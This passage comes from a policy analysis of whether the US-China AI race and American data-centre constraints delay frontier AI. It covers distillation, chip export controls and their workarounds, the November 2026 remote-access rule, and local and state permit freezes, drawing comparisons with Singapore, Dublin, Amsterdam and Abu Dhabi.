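Chinese models have stayed roughly the same distance behind the leading models for years, which could happen whether their developers mostly copy the leaders or work independently. A follower that mostly copies stays behind by the time it takes to copy. An independent follower also keeps a constant distance if its compute grows as fast as the leader's, and Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap has changed little.

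A rough calculation gives some idea of how much followers might be copying. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. The amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A developer that improved at both rates would multiply its effective compute by about seven each year, so having a tenth of the leader's compute would put it about 14 months behind.

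The average measured gap is half of that, which is what a roughly threefold shortage of compute would produce. That leaves another factor of three to explain. Distillation could account for it, since Epoch AI credits it with reducing compute needs several-fold. But followers may also use compute more efficiently, and leaders spend much of theirs on serving customers. The calculation is therefore consistent with followers depending heavily on leaders, but it doesn't show that they do.

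The history of the gap doesn't settle how much followers depend on leaders either. On Epoch AI's index, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about nine by November. Between August and October 2025, Chinese laboratories began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 considers distillation one possible reason, along with luck, the choice of laboratories to compare, and catching up being easier than leading. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores can't show whether Chinese models' abilities come from Chinese engineering or from copying.

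If followers work independently of the leader, a slowdown by all American companies would delay the frontier by at most their lead of four to eight months. If a delay to the leader also delays followers by half as long, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply, American companies could delay their own progress by eight to 16 months before a Chinese developer overtook them. Abu Baker argues that a slowdown of one month would not endanger the American lead, and almost every measurement supports that under either assumption.

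How much a follower relies on the leader probably depends on whether it is trying to catch up or move ahead. Distillation, imitation and theft can bring it up to the leader's level, but only its own research can take it further. At the rates Gan inferred, a follower that had caught up with a halted leader would need about 29 months to make the progress the leader used to make in six. It would need less time if its compute grew or if AI did more of the research. Still, a Chinese company that had just caught up would be unlikely to continue at the pace of the American companies it had been following.

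### Forecasts for 2027

In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap between US and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, mainly because Chinese companies would be short of chips. It added that leaders can run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may already be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts a lag of up to nine months, with export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the causes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* predicts a lead of years if the United States closes the loopholes on chips, models and chipmaking tools, a policy that is not fully in place.

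scaling01's trend lines disagree with each other. Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, and never on Epoch AI's. The autumn's results favour the second. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas the average gap between closed and open-weight models had been eight points earlier in the year.

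A longer lead would not necessarily let the leader slow down for longer. Restrictions on distillation lengthen the lead, but they also reduce φ, the share of the leader's delay that passes to the follower. If they doubled a lead of seven months to 14 and cut φ from 0.5 to zero, the leader could slow down by 14 months without losing first place, the same as before the restrictions (7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14).

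## Have export controls on chips slowed AI or moved it?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules almost every year since. Chinese developers have responded by renting chips in other countries, buying smuggled ones, switching to Chinese chips and finding ways to train models with fewer chips. The controls have probably slowed these developers by some months. They have not delayed the most advanced AI, because the companies developing it are American and can buy the chips freely.

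### Why advanced chips are hard to replace

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip or its most important parts. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. Each chip needs stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. To print the finest circuits, a factory needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

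ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. Chinese factories use older machines whose light has a wavelength about 14 times as long, so they print the finest patterns in several passes. This works, but each extra pass takes time and spoils some of the chips. The factories can't get EUV machines by paying more, because no other company sells them.

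Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American software or machinery, and American law covers chips made with it. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs an American licence to supply restricted chips to a Chinese customer. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists strangling the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries as the first aim of the 2022 controls.

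### Four years of rules and workarounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a licence only if it was powerful and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept selling to China by making two versions, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The bureau later judged that these chips gave "nearly comparable" ability to train models, according to The Republic of Agora (2025).

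CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults officials for putting too much weight on the speed of connections between chips and for underestimating how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, rented restricted Nvidia A100s through third parties, and that another, SenseTime, was accused of buying restricted chips through intermediaries. The controls also aimed to keep Chinese factories from getting past 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

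In October 2023 the bureau dropped its connection-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. A Chinese company now needed a licence to buy the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company without one. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly 20 years the government had not counted cloud computing as an export.

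The next large package, in December 2024, restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking machines. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, it also added 140 companies to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the chips worldwide through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which sorted countries into tiers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculates that each country in the middle tier could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. The framework would also have banned renting restricted chips to Chinese customers abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce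 the framework.

That announcement caused confusion about which older rules still applied. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have used this confusion to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence (Reuters, cited in Quartz, 2026). On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that these subsidiaries had needed licences all along. The bureau also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had.

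The government had meanwhile relaxed other controls. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a new rule on companies owned by firms on the Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 it began judging licence applications for chips such as the H200, an H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and sellers had to show that they were not diverting factory capacity from American customers.

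Few of these chips seem to have reached China. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s there, although it holds some licences. China's government, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips, withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

### Renting chips in other countries

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that data centres abroad supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rule of November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this overseas computing power would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

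If both figures are right, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, with 2.3 million in China and the rest rented abroad. Even if the number in China doubled in 2027, the rented share would still rise from 30% to about 38%, so the controls would restrict a smaller share of the total.

Both figures are uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. It also cites analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimated about 1 million but thought this would raise China's total by at least 80%, making the rented share at least 44%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know the answer either unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

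Renting chips abroad moves AI development with little delay. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by other companies, using chips from the same families as the H100 and A100. TechSpot quotes a Singapore-based data-centre executive who called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware while obeying the rules. The developer loses some time negotiating a lease and has to send its data abroad.

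### Smuggled chips

The largest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data about the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s, or as much computing power as Chinese companies are thought to rent.

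Much of the firm's evidence is private, but it has published some trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of this gap has a harmless explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are not restricted. Nanos and colleagues reply that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The prices are good evidence that AI servers reach China through these countries, but they don't show which chips the servers contain, whether anyone had a licence, or that the total is 1.5 gigawatts.

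Official evidence confirms smuggling, but on a much smaller scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

A much larger case is still open. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. They suspect the Singapore company, which provides computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, though a listing requires much less proof than a conviction.

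Chinese planning documents suggest an intermediate figure. Bloomberg found 39 planned data centres in western China whose developers intended to install over 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. These plans don't prove that anyone has obtained the chips. Overall, smuggling has brought in at least thousands of chips and perhaps a million, but the evidence for the upper figure comes mostly from one firm.

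### Chinese chips

Huawei makes the most important Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times that of an H100. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Those 910Cs together equal about 690,000 H100s. The H200 matches the H100 in raw speed, so the shipment that Beijing kept in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all the 910Cs sold.

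Cottier and Bye also used satellite pictures to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that how much electricity the computers could use. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times its capacity.

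Chinese companies would buy more domestic chips if they could. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips, an analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues. Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were catching up in computing power and data transfer speed but that major bottlenecks remained. The long waits, more than a year after that comparison, suggest that production is still one of those bottlenecks.

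### What DeepSeek's efficiency shows

People who argue that better methods can make up for missing chips usually cite DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. V3 was close to the best American models then. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. American companies were spending far more on comparable models.

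DeepSeek used chips very efficiently. Its V3 model activates only a small part of its network for each piece of text, and its engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. They also arranged the work so that the H800's slow connections to other chips mattered less.

But DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips the controls had failed to cover, but is little evidence of what it could do without them. The $5.6 million figure also leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

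Efficient methods don't close the gap by themselves either, because DeepSeek published most of them, and an American company can apply them to ten times as many chips. Chinese developers may have a new method to themselves for some months, but both sides benefit once it is published. If American companies had overlooked these methods, the controls may even have advanced the frontier a little by pushing Chinese developers to invent them.

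### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US government finally restricted the renting of chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

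The rule took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews each application separately.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The bureau calculates a chip's score by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been almost three times the limit. Splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings doesn't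 avoid the limit, because linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future access to American chips. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the seller reports the sale.

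The first effects came within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might cut its long-term target for building data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. According to Nanos and colleagues, some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they can't deliver servers already on order.

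These reports come from the rule's first three weeks. Executives also have reason to exaggerate, since the rule gives them an excuse for a late model. But lenders lose business when they refuse a loan, so their reaction is better evidence that people expect the rule to be enforced.

Losing 30% of its chips would set a developer back by about two months, on a rough calculation that assumes its effective compute grows about sevenfold a year. The rented share might reach 38% by the end of 2027, and losing it then would cause a delay of nearly three months. Companies without their own data centres would be set back further. The Maybank analyst expects Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they may have to rent from their Chinese competitors.

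Chinese companies still have several ways to get computing power:

- The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. A company could run these abroad and use the chips this frees in China to train models.
- Many separate data centres could each rent out fewer than 760 H100s. This would suit experiments and serving customers better than a large training run.
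- Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate has not.
- The government can grant licences. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a scenario in which President Trump reaches a bargain with China and lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies.

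### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Supporters of the controls point to China's chip shortage. Chinese companies queue for domestic chips, and their executives blame American rules for delays. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s, sold in 2026, would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would also have provided slightly more than the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies might have rented by the end of 2027.

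The controls cause only part of the shortage. American companies have more money to spend, and Beijing has turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. The average capability gap has stayed near seven months through four years of controls. That could mean the controls achieved little, or that Chinese developers would have caught up without them. Tencent and Alibaba can afford many more chips than they have, which favours the second explanation.

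Huang and others argue that the controls will defeat their own purpose. While Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to use Huawei's, which are slower and need different software. Once they can't buy Nvidia's, they become customers of a Chinese industry that will eventually need nothing from the United States. Nvidia has billions of dollars of sales at stake, but people without that interest make the same argument. Experts told AFP that the November rule adds to the incentive to develop Chinese chips (Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026)). Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, concluded that China can't depend on the goodwill of American executives.

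One reply to Huang is that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. Another is that Chinese chipmakers have more orders than they can fill. SMIC's factories are almost full, so another customer only adds to the backlog. Faster growth depends on chipmaking machines and memory, which other controls restrict. A third reply is that offering H200s did not keep China dependent on American chips, because Beijing refused many of them. Huang's side can answer that Beijing refused because it had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American supplies.

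Rhodium Group's two scenarios allow a more exact comparison. They give the ratio between all the AI compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies in 2030:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement on renting, smuggling and H200s | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

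If Huang is entirely right, Chinese chip production grows fast under strict enforcement and slowly otherwise, and the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still produce a larger gap before then, since Rhodium Group puts the 2027 ratio at 12 to 1 under strict enforcement and 7 to 1 with regulated renting. After 2030, however, the United States would have much less power to restrict China, because China would be making its own chips.

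The choice therefore depends partly on when the most dangerous systems will arrive. Strict controls look better if they arrive before 2030, even on Huang's assumption, but the argument about self-sufficiency is stronger if they arrive much later. Rhodium Group expects the administration to adopt neither policy in full, because it fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

### A longer lead and an unchanged frontier

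Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute, from 6:1 to 12:1. By the same rough calculation as before, halving a follower's relative compute sets it back about four months. A seven-month lead would grow to about 11 months, slightly less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. The change would be gradual because chips already in use keep working for years and new ones take about four months to go from the factory to a working data centre.

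The leader would reach each new capability on the same date as before, or might get there slightly earlier by using chips that Chinese companies can't. If Chinese companies have 3.3 million H100-equivalents and the United States has six times as many, American developers have about 20 million. If they took over all 1 million that Chinese companies rent, they would have 5% more, which is equivalent to about nine days of progress. The actual effect is probably smaller, since buyers elsewhere would get some of the chips.

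Export controls on a country that is behind in AI gain time for some purposes. If a model can find weaknesses in software, delaying a second country's similar model by four months leaves four more months to repair the software.

Chip controls give alignment researchers more time only if the leader uses its longer lead to go more slowly. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which would make chip controls a condition for slowing down. Rhodium Group describes the same reasoning among those who want the strictest controls. Chip controls have an advantage here over restrictions on distillation, because they lengthen the lead without necessarily making the follower less dependent on the leader's work. Four more months of lead allow the leader to slow down by four more months without losing first place, or by eight if the follower is dependent enough that half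 of any delay to the leader passes to it.

The leader can't save these months of lead indefinitely. If Chinese chip production grows fast, the leader's compute advantage over China under strict enforcement falls from 12 to 1 in 2027 to 5 to 1 in 2030, and the lead shrinks by about five months even if the leader never slows down.

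## Do permit and power delays for data centres slow AI or move it?

Export controls mostly slow the followers, whereas delays to American data centres affect the leading companies, which build most of their computing capacity in the United States. These delays could in principle postpone the most advanced AI, but so far they have done so by perhaps a week. Developers usually find another county or another source of power, and many delays affect steps that were not holding up the project. A long freeze on permits in Texas, or shortages of equipment that every site needs, would postpone advanced AI for longer.

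### The step that finishes last

The developer of a large data centre first buys land or an option on it. It applies to the local council for zoning, to the state for air and water permits, and to the utility for a grid connection. It also orders transformers, chips and perhaps gas turbines. Construction begins once the building permits arrive, while many of the other steps continue.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts construction of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about two years and $32 billion. For smaller projects, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical building time of 12 to 18 months. The longest waits are for the grid. The head of NextEra, America's largest electric utility by market value, told analysts that connections take five to seven years in some areas, according to S&P Global. Adding estimates from Epoch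 AI for chips and the largest projects gives this picture:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Buying chips | about 6 months |
| Building an ordinary data centre | 12 to 18 months |
| Building a campus of about 1 gigawatt | about 2 years |
| Building a very large campus or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Getting a grid connection in the slowest areas | 5 to 7 years |

A data centre can open only when the building, the power and the chips are all ready. Suppose the chips will be ready in month 20, the building in month 24 and the gas plant that powers the site in month 30. If the council takes six months longer to approve the building, the site still opens in month 30, but if the state takes six months longer to approve the gas plant, the opening moves to month 36.

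Developers can also shorten a step by paying more or accepting something worse. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, reportedly built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Meta has put computers in tents that take about six months to erect, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). Many developers install gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for the grid. Abilene starts on its own gas power and connects to the grid later. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. A five-year queue for the grid has therefore changed how data centres get electricity much more than when they open.

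### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town sided with the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them altogether. Over the whole year, 46 of 47 votes favoured tighter control, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

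*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes voters' anger over electricity bills and pollution. They were not trying to slow AI research. About three in four voters opposed a new data centre in their own community, according to the AP survey cited in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026). Someone with that view can be content for it to be built in the next state.

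State governments have moved more slowly. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted almost 400 new bills on data centres in Congress and the states within 12 months. About 11% of the 2026 bills dealt with incentives for developers, down from 32% in Bernard's earlier review. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums. In July, New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium, which stops projects above 50 megawatts for up to a year. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter law was on its way to the governor by December.

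A national moratorium would leave developers no other state to move to. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in March, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes few people expect it to pass.

### How much capacity have the refusals held up?

Estimates of how much local opposition holds up data centres differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, that sum would buy about 5 gigawatts, or more if the announced prices exclude chips. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by local bans at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027.

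The lower figure is closer to what matters for AI, because many announced projects have no financing, no equipment on order and no grid study. SemiAnalysis says that proposals for more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) are waiting for grid connections in the United States, about 16 times the 62 gigawatts it expects the country to add in 2028. Refusing a project that would not have been built anyway does not reduce capacity, and a developer that loses a good site has many others to consider.

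The same confusion affected an alarm earlier in the year. Sightline Climate, a data company, reported in February that as much as half of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 could be late, because up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis replied in June that Sightline had counted uncertain projects and missed many real ones. Satellite pictures showed that the two largest American cloud companies alone were building more than the 5 gigawatts Sightline had found under construction in the whole country. SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the big cloud companies' own sites by only 1% in six months, according to Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reply. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and has a reputation to defend, but satellite pictures of construction are better evidence than press releases.

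Local pauses also tend to miss well-advanced projects. SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimates that about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity lay inside areas with local restrictions in September, but only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay. Most of the rest already had legal protection or would not need the relevant approval until after the pause ended.

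### Cancelled, shrunk or moved

None of these counts records whether a refused project was built elsewhere, so they can't be used to calculate a leakage rate. Individual projects have had different outcomes. In New Mexico, permit problems pushed a site for the software company Oracle back from 2026 to 2029. Kevin O'Leary said a Utah project he backs will shrink because legislators demanded cuts, according to a headline in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. That city, Monterey Park, passed its ban with 88% of the vote after a fight over one proposed building.

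The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to a ban by turning to neighbouring states with weaker protections. This is technically easy because data centres don't need to be near their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a typical long answer. During training, no users are waiting for a response. Developers choose sites mainly for power, and the largest data centres are already going to the South and Midwest, which have plentiful gas and fewer rules.

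Leakage from a single county is therefore probably close to 100% for projects that had a real chance of opening. The developer loses the time it takes to prepare another site, or less if it already has one. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, all due in 2027. A company with several of those can put its chips in whichever is ready.

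### The freeze in Texas

Texas is different because it accounts for almost 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott's administration began an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid, and on 21 September it stopped issuing state environmental permits for data centres. Developers who wanted to avoid the queue by burning gas on site need one of those permits, so the freeze blocks the main way around a grid delay as well as the grid itself.

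The grid operator plans to file its audit on 10 December, and Abbott could have lifted the freeze soon afterwards. But Gina Hinojosa defeated him in November after promising a moratorium until legislators pass new rules. The legislature's regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027. Barkin and colleagues estimate that the freeze would last about eight months in total if it ran through the session, and almost a year if it ran until new rules took effect. Republicans still control the state senate, so the two parties will have to agree on the rules.

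Governors or governors-elect in nine states have imposed or promised a pause. Thomas (2026) puts these states' planned data centre capacity at 158.6 gigawatts, more than half of it in Texas (*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*). Investors took the election results seriously, and the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology shares fell 6.4% two days after the election (Stock and Thornton 2026, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*).

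Thomas's figures include many projects that will never open, and most of the pauses the governors promised would last only until new rules are ready. The pledges also concern new construction, and about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets is already being built. The pauses could delay capacity due in 2028, since most of that year's projects have not started. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that states with a pro-pause candidate had about 30 gigawatts scheduled for 2028.

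### Singapore and Johor

Singapore paused data centre approvals for several years while there was open land across the border. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it was worried about land and electricity. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. The government ended the pause in 2022, then chose applicants under strict efficiency rules and awarded only about 80 megawatts to four operators in 2023.

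The Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, has cheaper land and power. Its data centre capacity grew from around 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over 1,000 by 2024, counting sites under construction and firm plans. People in the industry often describe this growth as overflow from Singapore.

Two years into Singapore's pause, Johor still had almost no data centre capacity, so the refused work did not simply move across the strait. Most of Johor's growth came after Singapore had reopened, when the AI boom had begun and Chinese companies were looking for chips they could rent abroad. Johor has also added more capacity than Singapore would probably have approved in three ordinary years. Counting all of it as displaced would give a leakage rate above 100%, which suggests that much of the growth had other causes. The pause probably determined where a regional industry would settle,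 and delayed some of its customers by two or three years.

It had little effect on frontier AI, because no leading developer depended on Singapore for training. Johor has since become more selective too, and by late 2024 a state committee had rejected nearly 30% of data centre applications, partly over water and power. A place that takes in displaced data centres can reach its own limits within a few years.

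### Dublin, Amsterdam and Abu Dhabi

Korolov (2026) points out in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that other governments have imposed limits too. Around Dublin, the main constraint is physical. Data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, and since about 2022 the grid operator, EirGrid, has in effect refused new connections for them in the capital. A developer with every planning permission would still have had to wait, so the refusal itself added less delay than its length suggests. Some developers also planned their own gas plants, as they do in Texas.

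Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality stopped issuing permits for new data centres for a year in 2019, then allowed limited growth. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest sites to two places in the north of the country. Meta gave up a large project at Zeewolde that year after local and national opposition, but it could still use its data centres elsewhere in Europe. In 2025 Amsterdam decided to allow no new data centres until at least 2030. Many customers want to be near the city's internet exchange, so some of that business will stay in crowded existing buildings, but AI training doesn't need to be near the exchange.

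If the whole United States refused permits or power for data centres, developers would have far fewer places to build. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centres would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and newer forecasts are higher. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. American companies are unlikely to move their main sites to China, for political reasons. They could build a few large campuses in other countries, but replacing the whole American programme would require years of power plant construction.

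The Gulf states are the most obvious destination, since they have gas, money and land. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and its partners plan to use 1 gigawatt. The full campus would provide only a twelfth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028.

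### Moving the site and moving control

An American company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi instead of Ohio keeps its own researchers and safety practices, so the move is much less dangerous than losing the lead to a careless rival. But the host gains some power over the developer. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator order large new users to use less power in an emergency. A foreign host could go much further by demanding access to models, favouring a customer it likes or threatening to cut off electricity in a dispute. The US government keeps some influence over the Gulf campuses because new chips need American licences, though a licence gives little control over chips already installed.

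Moving data centres abroad may also make AI models easier to steal. Epoch AI considers gigawatt sites hard to secure anywhere, because thousands of people from many firms help to build them. If a foreign intelligence service obtained a frontier model from a data centre on its own territory, the move would have changed who controls the most capable systems. This risk is much smaller when a local refusal sends training to another American state.

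### Shortages that every site shares

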